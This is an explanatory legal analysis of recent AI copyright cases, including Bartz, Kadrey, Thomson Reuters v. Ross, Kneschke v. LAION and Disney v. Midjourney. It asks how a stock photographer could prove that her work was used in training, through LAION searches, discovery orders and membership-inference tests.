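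How Anthropic obtained the books mattered more than how it used them for its model. According to Music Business Worldwide, the company spent millions of dollars on printed books, which it scanned and destroyed, and Alsup accepted this. Anthropic had also downloaded about seven million books from pirate libraries, and he held that keeping them in a permanent general-purpose library was not fair use. The parties settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

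*Bartz* offers a stock photographer little help with lost sales. If a generator learns from her photograph of a lighthouse and then makes different lighthouses, Alsup would presumably treat it like a student who has browsed the agency's website. An argument about how the developer got the photograph is more promising. But developers copy most images in a web-scraped training set from pages anyone can view, and *Bartz* doesn't settle how to treat images that were neither taken from a pirate library nor purchased.

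### Kadrey and market dilution

Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he rejected the comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write. He thought a language model could let one person produce countless competing books with hardly any time or effort, which teaching children could not do.

Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book. The first was that the model might reproduce the book, but even an expert could not get Meta's model, Llama, to return more than about fifty words of any plaintiff's book. The second was that authors lose the fee they could have charged for a training licence. He rejected this as circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the training is not fair use.

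Chhabria's third possibility was market dilution, in which a model floods the market with non-infringing works that buyers accept as substitutes. He thought this would often defeat fair use. Meta won because the thirteen authors had barely raised the argument and offered no useful evidence for it. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm. The law firm Fenwick describes the opinion as a roadmap for authors in other lawsuits. The thirteen authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

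Dilution is controversial because copyright has traditionally dealt with harm caused by taking protected expression. A rival who photographs the same lighthouse may take all of a photographer's customers without infringing. If a judge counts sales lost to non-infringing outputs, the photographer in effect gets some protection for her subject and style, which copyright denies her. Chhabria answers that the fourth factor concerns the effect of the *use*, and the use here is the unlicensed copying of her whole photograph. That answer is respectable, but it makes a company liable for competition that would be lawful from a human photographer.

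Stock photography may be the best place to try the dilution theory. Chhabria expected dilution to hurt ordinary romance and spy novels more than books by famous authors, whose readers want those authors in particular. Someone who licenses a stock picture of a lighthouse at dusk often doesn't mind which lighthouse it is. A news photographer is less exposed, because a generated picture can't document what happened at a protest. Generic photographs, though among the hardest to protect against similar outputs, may be among the easiest to show losses for. EVOX alleges market harm of this sort.

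The photographer would still have to prove that the copying caused the loss. Suppose an agency's sales of lighthouse pictures fall from 1,000 licences a year to 600 after a generator appears. If a generator trained entirely on licensed and public-domain pictures would have taken 300 of those 400 sales anyway, the unlicensed copying caused only the other 100 losses. The comparison is realistic, because Adobe already sells a generator that it says it trained on such pictures. A single photographer would also struggle to prove causation, because removing one photograph from two billion would hardly change the generator. She can reply that courts also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did.

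### The Copyright Office's view

The Copyright Office had supported a dilution theory in its training report a month before *Kadrey*. It acknowledged that the theory was untested, but thought the speed and scale of generation posed a serious risk to markets for the same kinds of work as those in the training data. It also rejected the comparison with human learning, reasoning that a student keeps only an imperfect impression of a book while a developer makes perfect copies, and that fair use has never let students copy whatever they want to learn from.

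The Office said that training for non-commercial research is likely to be fair if it doesn't let users reproduce the works. At the other extreme, it said that a developer is unlikely to succeed with a fair use defence after copying creative works from pirate sources to generate competing material when it could reasonably have bought a licence.

The Copyright Office gave the example of a model trained on sound recordings. It considered using the model to generate music modestly transformative at best, because the music would be aimed at the same listeners as the recordings. Using the model to remove distortion from old recordings would be more transformative. Similarly, one company might use a model trained on stock pictures to sell new stock pictures, while another uses it to clean up grainy snapshots. The first company would have a weaker defence, even if the copies made in training were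 identical. That seems a sensible application of *Warhol*.

The Office also disagreed with Chhabria about licensing, and thought lost fees should count where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. Photographers have a good factual case, because Shutterstock, a large stock agency, has licensed pictures to OpenAI for training. But such deals don't answer the objection that the argument is circular, since a cautious company might pay for something it could lawfully take for free.

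### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first federal appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a rival legal database whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains that a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

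On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld that decision. Judge Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training was an intermediate step, but it led to a product that did much the same job as Westlaw. She called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

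The ruling is useful to photographers because it means a developer can lose on fair use even if its product never shows users anything that belongs to the claimant. ROSS's search engine returned only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns.

The rulings on the individual factors differed as follows. The last column gives the trial court's findings in *Ross*, made in February 2025.

| Factor | *Bartz*, training | *Kadrey* | *Ross*, trial court |
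|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Meta | Favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Favoured the authors | Favoured the authors | Favoured ROSS |
| Amount used | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Meta | Favoured ROSS |
| Effect on the market | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Meta, for lack of evidence | Favoured Thomson Reuters |

A stock agency could argue that it has a stronger case than Thomson Reuters, because photographs are usually more creative than headnotes and a generator may compete for the same customers. But ROSS's product created no new expression, and its executives openly hoped to replace Westlaw. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) contrasts that direct competition with the broader suits against OpenAI and Meta. The Third Circuit stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, although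 lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The decision doesn't bind the California courts hearing *Andersen*, EVOX's suit and Getty's. It would have helped Getty in Delaware, but Getty had moved its case out of that state thirteen months before the Third Circuit ruled. ROSS has said it will ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, but PayAuthors had found no petition by early October (*ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). The usual ninety-day period for filing one ends on 28 December 2026.

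### The lyrics and Books3 cases

Two California cases may produce the next rulings. When the parties in *In re Mosaic LLM* filed their motions, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits, counted only four cases other than *Ross* that had reached summary judgment. None of the four is about images.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers say that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers want Judge Eumi Lee to reject fair use for both the training and the outputs. Anthropic has asked her to rule that the training was fair use, and argues that users are responsible for any lyrics in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against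 the music publishers* (2026).

Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026 without ruling (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). She seemed open to the defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Pictures would be at least as difficult, because a generator's outputs might include near copies, collages with a recognisable fragment and entirely new scenes, and a judge would have to decide whether all of them affect the fairness of a single act of training.

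In early November, a California judge dismissed further claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Law360's summary does not mention a ruling on fair use.

*In re Mosaic LLM* may be the first real test of dilution evidence. Authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, which admits downloading Books3, a collection of pirated books. The parties are already arguing over a research paper on dilution. Judge Charles Breyer will hear their summary judgment motions on 18 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). If he accepts evidence that generated books displace books written by people, photographers will have a model for their own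 expert reports.

### Text and data mining in Europe

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining rather than a four-factor test. It defines text and data mining broadly, as automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns and correlations.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. A photographer can't opt out of this exception. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material on the open web, the owner has to reserve the right in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means. The United Kingdom's mining exception covers only non-commercial research.

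Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found one of his pictures in LAION-5B, a list of image links and captions that the non-profit association LAION had compiled. LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of the picture from the website of Bigstock, a stock agency, and used software to check that the picture matched its caption. It then published the link and the caption. Kneschke sued LAION only over the download. Bigstock's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs from downloading or scraping its content.

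The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION on 27 September 2024, holding that the research exception applied. The court reasoned that assembling a dataset is an early step in research and that LAION published the result free of charge. Commercial companies could also use the dataset, but that did not make LAION's own work commercial, and Kneschke had not shown that such a company controlled LAION. The court rejected LAION's argument that the download was merely temporary copying, because LAION had made the copy deliberately to analyse it.

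That was enough to decide the case, so the court did not have to rule on the general exception in Article 4. It nevertheless suggested that Bigstock's terms might be a valid opt-out, because software that can understand ordinary language can read a plain prohibition in a website's terms. On this reasoning, it would be odd for AI companies to build such software and then claim that their crawlers can't read the prohibition.

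Kneschke appealed, and the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court ruled against him on 10 December 2025. This time LAION succeeded under both exceptions. The appeal judges took a stricter view of the opt-out and asked what software could do in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. Kneschke had not shown that a crawler could then reliably find and interpret a prohibition written in ordinary prose. The judges allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

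Their approach gives developers some certainty, because whether a download was lawful depends on the technology available at the time. It also means the same sentence on Bigstock's website might be a valid opt-out for a download made in 2026. A photographer is safer using a signal designed for machines, such as robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should avoid.

*Kneschke* concerned compiling a dataset, so it doesn't settle whether a company may train a commercial generator on the pictures. The EU's AI Act of 2024 suggests that Article 4 can cover training, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under that article. Opponents reply that the legislators of 2019 were thinking of analysis, and that generating substitutes for the analysed works goes well beyond it. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court accepted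 that the exception can cover copies made to prepare a training set, but not the retention of memorised works in the model.

An opt-out on a photographer's own website may not keep her picture out of a dataset. If she licenses the lighthouse photograph to forty travel sites and only her own site has the right robots.txt file, a crawler can collect the picture from any of the others, where her reservation doesn't appear. She could put the reservation in the image file, but many websites remove that information when they resize a picture.

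## Disney v. Midjourney: prompts as evidence, and who makes the copy

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in the federal court in Los Angeles in June 2025. Warner Bros. filed its own suit in September, and Judge John Kronstadt now has both cases. The studios readily found outputs that closely resemble their work, which photographers suing over generated images often struggle to do. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, the Disney and Universal complaint says the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" produced a picture much like Disney's Chewbacca. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* adds that, in the studios' account, even a simple prompt that doesn't identify a character can produce an image of one.

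### Why characters are easier to protect than photographs

The copyright in a photograph covers a particular arrangement of elements, which is why Jacobus Rentmeester lost his case against Nike. Copyright in a film or comic can also cover a character, separately from any one picture of it. The Ninth Circuit set out its test in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about a man who sold replicas of the Batmobile. To be protected, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression.

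The Batmobile qualified for copyright protection as a character, although its design had changed over the years. Because DC Comics owned the character, it could stop someone from building a car that matched no single drawing. EVOX photographs other companies' cars, so it has no comparable right in what its pictures show.

An image generator might show Chewbacca on a beach, eating ice cream. No film contains that scene, but a judge who filtered out unprotected elements such as the beach and the ice cream would still have Chewbacca's face, fur and bandolier. In *Rentmeester*, the same filtering removed Michael Jordan, and differences in pose, background and framing helped Nike. Here, those differences would only put the studio's character in a new scene.

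Copying in fact is also easier to prove, because nobody is likely to invent Chewbacca twice.

The rule has limits that have worked in Disney's favour. In *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), the creator of the Moodsters, five colour-coded characters who each stood for an emotion, sued over the film *Inside Out*. She lost because the Moodsters' names and appearance had changed too much and they were not distinctive enough. Anyone may also draw a tall, hairy alien. The American copyright in the earliest Mickey Mouse cartoons expired at the start of 2024. A photographer could own a character if she invented a distinctive puppet and used it in many pictures. The white kitchen chair from the imagined lighthouse photograph would not qualify, however often she used it, because it is ordinary.

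### The June 2026 ruling on unused prompts

Midjourney wanted to know how the studios had obtained their examples. The studios agreed to disclose the prompts behind the images in their complaints and the other images those prompts returned at the same time. They refused to disclose the prompts their lawyers had tried but not used, or the outputs of those prompts.

On 15 June 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, sided with the studios. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet) sets out the judge's reasoning. Midjourney had argued that the studios could exaggerate the number of infringing outputs and pass off images their lawyers had engineered as the work of ordinary users. Richlin answered that the unused prompts were "infinitesimal" beside the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios'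 works. The two sides were already arranging to sample the subscriber prompts.

He also held that the unused prompts were work product, meaning material that a party prepares for litigation and can usually keep from its opponent. He gave them especially strong protection because the choice of prompts reveals what a lawyer thinks about the case.

Midjourney replied that the studios had given up this protection by typing the prompts into its service, whose terms make prompts and outputs public by default. Richlin disagreed, because investigating a claim before suing is a normal part of litigation. He added that Midjourney could look for the prompts in its own records. Finding them may be difficult if the lawyers used accounts that Midjourney can't connect to the studios.

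Tushnet objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how much effort it takes to produce an infringing output, which many people consider relevant to fair use. As one solution, she suggests letting the company first present evidence that its safeguards work. The studios would then have to rebut it, perhaps without disclosing their lawyers' prompts.

Other courts have been more willing to examine how a party's examples were produced. *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney’s motion to compel discovery* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the magistrate judge in *Concord v. Anthropic* considered the number of prompts relevant. *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes an order to disclose the prompts an expert had used to analyse documents, though the court suspended the order while considering an objection.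 A photographer who asks an expert to test a generator should therefore expect questions about failed attempts.

Richlin's order may also change. Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, reports that the company again asked for all the studios' prompts when it challenged the order. Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* reports that, at the hearing, Kronstadt questioned Richlin's limits on a separate request about the studios' own AI development.

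### How selected outputs can mislead

Suppose a complaint contains twenty clear pictures of Chewbacca. They are equally similar to Disney's character whether the lawyers needed 25 attempts to get them or 25,000. But 25 attempts would suggest that ordinary subscribers get such pictures easily, while 25,000 would suggest that they rarely do, or that Midjourney's filters usually work.

Selecting outputs is a bigger problem for photographs because it can create false evidence of copying. Suppose a generator never trained on the lighthouse photograph, but a user asks it for "lighthouse at dusk, white chair in a shallow pool". If one output in 500 places everything roughly as the photographer did, 2,000 attempts will produce four such pictures on average. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − (499/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. A judge who saw only the closest match might conclude that the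 generator had copied the photograph.

Failed prompts can mislead too. A lawyer who tests a company's filters with odd spellings may collect thousands of failures that are poor evidence of what ordinary users see. If the thousandth attempt returns a near copy of a photograph, the 999 earlier failures don't make that image any less similar to the photograph.

### What a fair sample would record

In August 2026, Richlin approved two agreements between the parties on how to sample what subscribers had generated. ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026) explains that Midjourney stores each prompt and its results as a "job". For each character or group of characters, the parties chose keywords, and Midjourney must produce a random sample of 385 jobs that match them.

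The number comes from a standard formula for estimating a percentage to within five points with 95 per cent confidence. The formula gives 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2, which rounds up to 385 jobs. The result is almost the same whether the keywords match 50,000 jobs or 50 million.

Midjourney has to run every job's identification number through a public scrambling function and select the 385 jobs with the lowest results, which prevents it from choosing favourable ones. It also gives the studios the full list of identification numbers, so they can repeat the selection and know the total number of jobs.

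The agreements also cover what Midjourney must record about each job. Twigger, in *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, lists more than a dozen items, including the full command, any source image and the earlier job that a user was revising. Two identical prompts count as two jobs, which preserves the number of attempts. With a few additions, the list would work for most claims about outputs:

| What to record | Reason |
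|---|---|
| Full prompt and any uploaded image | The user may have supplied the resemblance |
| Every attempt, including repeats and revisions | One success in three differs from one in 3,000 |
| Every output, including poor ones | The best picture may be unusual |
| Settings, including the number that fixes the starting noise | Someone else can repeat the test |
| Model version and date | Another version may behave differently |
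| Anything the filters blocked | The model may be able to make pictures that the service withholds |

The model version matters in this case because Midjourney has to hand over training data for versions 4 to 8, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

A sample of 385 jobs gives imprecise estimates of rare results. If eight of the jobs depicted the character, the true share could be about 1 to 4 per cent, or 100,000 to 400,000 pictures among ten million jobs. The sample also includes only jobs whose prompts contain the keywords, so it can't measure how often the model produces a character nobody mentioned. Experts may use the sample to estimate how many outputs depict a character, but Midjourney can still argue that those outputs don't infringe.

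A photographer would have more trouble with this method, because no keyword picks out one photograph of a lighthouse. She could supplement it with a controlled test, fixing the prompts and the number of attempts in advance. For example, she might request "lighthouse at dusk" 1,000 times, add "white chair" for another 1,000, and describe her whole composition for the last 1,000. If close matches appeared only in the last group, her description might explain them. The company would have much more difficulty explaining matches in the first group.

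### Whether the user or the company makes the copy

Even if an output infringes, the studios have to show that Midjourney is responsible for it. Someone who makes or displays a copy is a direct infringer, and American courts require "volitional conduct". The Ninth Circuit mainly asks whether the defendant's own actions directly caused the copy, although the phrase suggests intention.

In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that a customer who pressed the record button on a cable company's remote recording service made the copy, even though the company owned and ran the equipment. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Zillow, a property website, did not directly infringe when its system automatically displayed most of the photographs that estate agents had supplied. Zillow was liable for several thousand photographs that its staff had selected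 and tagged for a searchable collection.

Midjourney can argue that its subscribers make the copies. Its answer to the complaint describes each output as a new image "synthesized from scratch, guided by user instruction". That description helps the company deny that it retrieves stored pictures, but it is awkward for the argument about subscribers because it makes the system sound like much more than a recorder. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) quotes Robert Rosenberg, an entertainment lawyer: "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work."

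Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished copy shops from video-on-demand services in his dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), a case about streaming television. A copy shop does not directly infringe when a customer photocopies a book, because the customer chooses what to copy. A video-on-demand service also responds automatically to its customers, but it chooses the films it offers. Midjourney falls somewhere between the two, because it chose the training data but did not choose to make any particular picture.

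The prompt may therefore be the best evidence of who supplied the protected expression. A subscriber who uploads a still from *Star Wars* and asks for a brighter version is like the customer at the photocopier. If someone types "superhero battle" and gets Superman, Midjourney supplied the character. The Chewbacca prompt is a harder case because the subscriber named the character but the model supplied his appearance. It would still be odd to treat the subscriber as the only maker of a picture he or she could not have drawn.

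The studios allege that Midjourney selects some outputs to advertise its service. For those outputs, it is much easier to say who makes the copy, because the company has chosen what to display.

### Cox v. Sony and Midjourney's motion

The studios have pleaded secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's infringement, as an alternative in case a court decides that subscribers make the copies. The Supreme Court narrowed one form of secondary liability, contributory infringement, on 25 March 2026.

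*Cox v. Sony* concerned an internet provider that kept serving customers whom record companies had accused of sharing music illegally. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the Court held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner must show that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, and knowing about the infringement was not enough. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept a broader rule.

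The ruling quickly affected AI cases. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the newspaper dropped its contributory claim. But a claim by authors against the chipmaker Nvidia survived a motion to dismiss. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that Nvidia's software allegedly included scripts for downloading a particular dataset that contained the authors' books.

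In July 2026, Midjourney asked Kronstadt to reject the studios' contributory claim without a trial. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), Midjourney argued that a service isn't liable merely because some users misuse it, and that the studios do not allege that it encouraged the misuse. The studios replied in August that Midjourney had misread *Cox*, which still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in mid-October, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

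It would be hard to show that Midjourney is tailored to infringement, because people also use it to make pictures that don't infringe anyone's copyright. The studios have a better chance of proving inducement if Midjourney promoted its service with their characters. They also complain that Midjourney filters violent and adult pictures but not their characters. That looks bad for Midjourney, but the Supreme Court said in *Grokster* (2005) that a failure to prevent infringement does not prove inducement without other evidence of intent. The studios have a stronger inducement claim in their separate suit against MiniMax, a Chinese company that advertised its video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket".

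If Midjourney wins this motion, it would still face the direct infringement claims and possible vicarious liability. A company can be vicariously liable when it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. The Supreme Court did not change that doctrine in *Cox*.

A contributory claim also needs actual infringement by users. In 2025, a judge dismissed such a claim against Anthropic because the music publishers had alleged only that unidentified people might ask for their lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The sampled jobs come from real subscribers, so they could help the studios meet this requirement.

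### Google in Europe and Ultraman in China

A similar question has reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Like Company v. Google*, where a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot repeated part of a news article. The Hungarian court's questions include whether the provider makes a reproduction when its chatbot displays such text in response to a user's prompt. The Court's Advocate General, whose opinion doesn't bind the judges, has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing responses, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

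Chinese courts reached different results on two services that generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, a dispute listed in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a service directly liable for its outputs and ordered it to block them. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the service used another company's model. Later that year, the Hangzhou Internet Court considered a platform where users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models. It held the platform liable for assisting its users, but not as a direct infringer. The Hangzhou ruling may be more relevant to a photographer whose pictures someone has used to train an add-on model, because the users in that case chose the pictures and the platform supplied the tools.

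## Finding out what a model was trained on

Disney can prove a good deal about Midjourney's training by prompting it to produce a picture of Chewbacca. A photographer whose pictures a generator never reproduces so clearly has to prove in some other way that the company trained on them. She can search a public index of training images, which costs almost nothing but works only for companies known to have used that index. A court order for the company's data can settle the question, but few photographers could afford to seek one. She can also test the model statistically, but these tests are weak for a single photograph and disputed even for a large collection.

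### Searching LAION-5B

The LAION-5B dataset became important evidence because anyone could download it. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software looked for images with alt-text, the short description a website attaches for screen readers and search engines. It downloaded each image, dropped very small files and very short texts, and used a network called CLIP to score how well the text fitted the picture. About 90 per cent of some 50 billion images scored too low, which left just under six billion.

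Each entry in the LAION data records the image's web address, text, height and width, its CLIP score, and the estimated likelihood that it has a watermark or is unsuitable for work. Entries have no field for the photographer or the licence, so a photographer can find her pictures by name only if a website put her name in the caption or the address. She can also search for file names, as EVOX did, or for her customers' domains. LAION published an index for finding pictures that resemble a given one, and the website Have I Been Trained? let artists search the data without technical skill. In 2023, Judge Orrick accepted search results of this kind as support for Sarah Andersen's allegation that her work was in the training data.

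A match proves that the link was on the list, but the developer may never have downloaded the picture. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10 per cent of the links tried were dead. It was also not certain that every listed image had reached Stable Diffusion, because a website can delete or replace the picture at an address. The photographer can reduce this uncertainty with an archived copy of the web page and the height and width in the LAION entry, which may show that the address led to her picture at the time.

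Developers also typically train on filtered parts of the list, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). Stable Diffusion's developers used three: the 2.32 billion entries with English captions, a high-resolution set of 170 million, and an "aesthetic" set of 120 million that software had rated as attractive. Only about 2 per cent of LAION-5B could be in the aesthetic set, so a match there is better evidence that a picture was used in training than a match in the full list. A picture whose only caption is in German would normally fall outside the English set. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) adds that companies have used the same rating software to curate internal datasets, which outsiders can't search.

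The version of the list matters too. LAION withdrew the original after researchers found links to suspected child abuse images, and later released a cleaned version. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), the safety revision removed 2,236 links, and the new list has about 5.5 billion entries. That is some 350 million fewer than the original count, so a photographer who can't find her work in the new list can't conclude that it was missing from the original.

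Finally, a match doesn't show that the developer lacked permission. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) distinguishes between being in a dataset and being there without authorisation. A stock agency may have licensed the picture for training under a clause the photographer didn't notice. Still, if a developer admits training on a particular part of LAION and the link to the picture worked at the time, a match is about the best evidence the photographer can get without suing. It doesn't help her with a generator whose developer now uses other data and won't identify it.

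### The order to copy Midjourney's data

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. will be able to examine Midjourney's training data directly. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge Richlin approved an agreement between the studios and Midjourney on how the company must hand over the data. PayAuthors reports that the agreement covers all the images and videos used to train image models 4 to 8 and the company's video model. Midjourney must identify every place it stores the data and transfer a complete copy to cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control and Midjourney can't access.

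The copy must include captions, other descriptive data and any embedding vectors Midjourney has kept. These vectors are numerical summaries that an expert can use to search for images similar to a given one. Midjourney must also supply an inventory of the files. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that the company left nothing out, and the studios may question that person under oath. The two sides share the transfer and storage costs.

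The artists in *Andersen* complained about the lack of a manifest in their *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed with the defendants in January. They said Stability had given them about 100 terabytes of training data in more than 260,000 files, with no inventory and no explanation of which files belonged to which model. Stability replied that it had produced the data as it kept it in the ordinary course of business. Runway produced more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data, while DeviantArt had no relevant LAION data to produce. The artists also said they were struggling to find a qualified machine learning expert willing to testify.

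The artists had less success than the studios in obtaining Midjourney's other datasets. Midjourney objected that its datasets ran to petabytes and that the artists' complaint mentioned only LAION-5B and LAION-400M. In June 2025, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* predicted that the judge would order Midjourney to produce any dataset likely to contain the artists' images. Eleven days later, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros instead held that datasets other than LAION were not relevant to the artists' copyright claims against Midjourney as pleaded. The artists could ask again only if they explained how the content of those datasets would help them answer Midjourney's fair use defence.

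A claimant needs the training data to find out which datasets contain her work, but a court may give her access only to the datasets she has already named. A photographer suing over a recent model should therefore describe the suspected copying broadly enough to cover training data from any source, and explain why she believes her pictures are in it.

### What a lone photographer could afford

At roughly $20 per terabyte a month, a common price for cloud storage, keeping Stability's 100 terabytes would cost about $2,000 a month, and a petabyte about $20,000. The lawyers and the expert would cost far more. If the photographer registered her picture in time, she could ask for statutory damages, which usually range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work. If she registered too late, she might recover little more than a licence fee. Either amount would be too small for a sensible lawyer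 to take on the lawsuit over a single lighthouse photograph.

The United States has a cheaper tribunal for small copyright disputes, the Copyright Claims Board, which charges $100 to bring a claim and can award up to $30,000. But it allows only limited exchange of evidence, and the company can refuse to take part. In the European Union, a judge can order a company to produce specified evidence once the claimant has presented what is reasonably available to her. A photographer who has found a link to her photograph in LAION is therefore better placed to get such an order than one who only suspects her work was used.

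She can't search the copy of Midjourney's data that the studios will hold, because only their lawyers and experts have access. If she brought her own suit in California, she would need her own lawyer, but she could ask to use evidence from the studios' case. The Ninth Circuit held in *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003) that courts should generally favour such requests from people with related lawsuits.

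A class action is more realistic, because one legal team can search the data on behalf of the whole class. After Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, authors could search for their books in a list of about 480,000 works. A similar list of photographs would be much harder to compile, because books have titles and ISBNs, while the same photograph may appear under many file names and with different crops.

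### Deleted training data

A disclosure order can't recover training images that a company has deleted. Companies delete them for ordinary reasons, including storage costs, privacy law and the discovery of illegal pictures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that deletion practices will come under scrutiny after the disclosure orders in AI cases.

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it then loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence can't be replaced, a judge may order measures under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to repair the harm to the other side. Before telling a jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable to the company, the judge must find that the company deleted it intending to deprive its opponent of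 it.

A developer that deleted its downloaded images in mid-2022, before anyone had sued over image generators, would probably face no penalty. Deleting them after the lawsuits of January 2023 would be much riskier. In either case, the photographer should ask for any remaining records, because a list of links, captions or embedding vectors may show that her picture was among the downloads even if the picture has been deleted.

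### Testing one photograph

A photographer who can't see the training data may be able to test the model instead. A diffusion model may predict noise slightly better on a photograph it trained on than on a new one. Researchers call a test based on this difference "membership inference." The tester adds noise to the photograph, has the model predict that noise, and measures the error. If the error is below a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the photograph was in the training set.

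The test works best with a moderate amount of noise, because the prediction is easy for any picture when there is very little noise and hard for every picture when there is a great deal. Even at a moderate level, the difference in error between pictures the model trained on and other pictures is small, and some photographs, such as one of plain blue sky, may produce a low error whether or not the model trained on them.

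In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) tried four such tests on eight diffusion models, with each test set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of the pictures outside the training set. At best, a test detected 5.57 per cent of the training pictures, and the tests' averages ranged from 1.03 to 2.18 per cent. Picking pictures at random would detect 1 per cent. These models had trained on at most about 1.3 million pictures, and the signal from one photograph among two billion is probably weaker still. In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) likewise found that tests which had looked successful became much less effective under realistic conditions.

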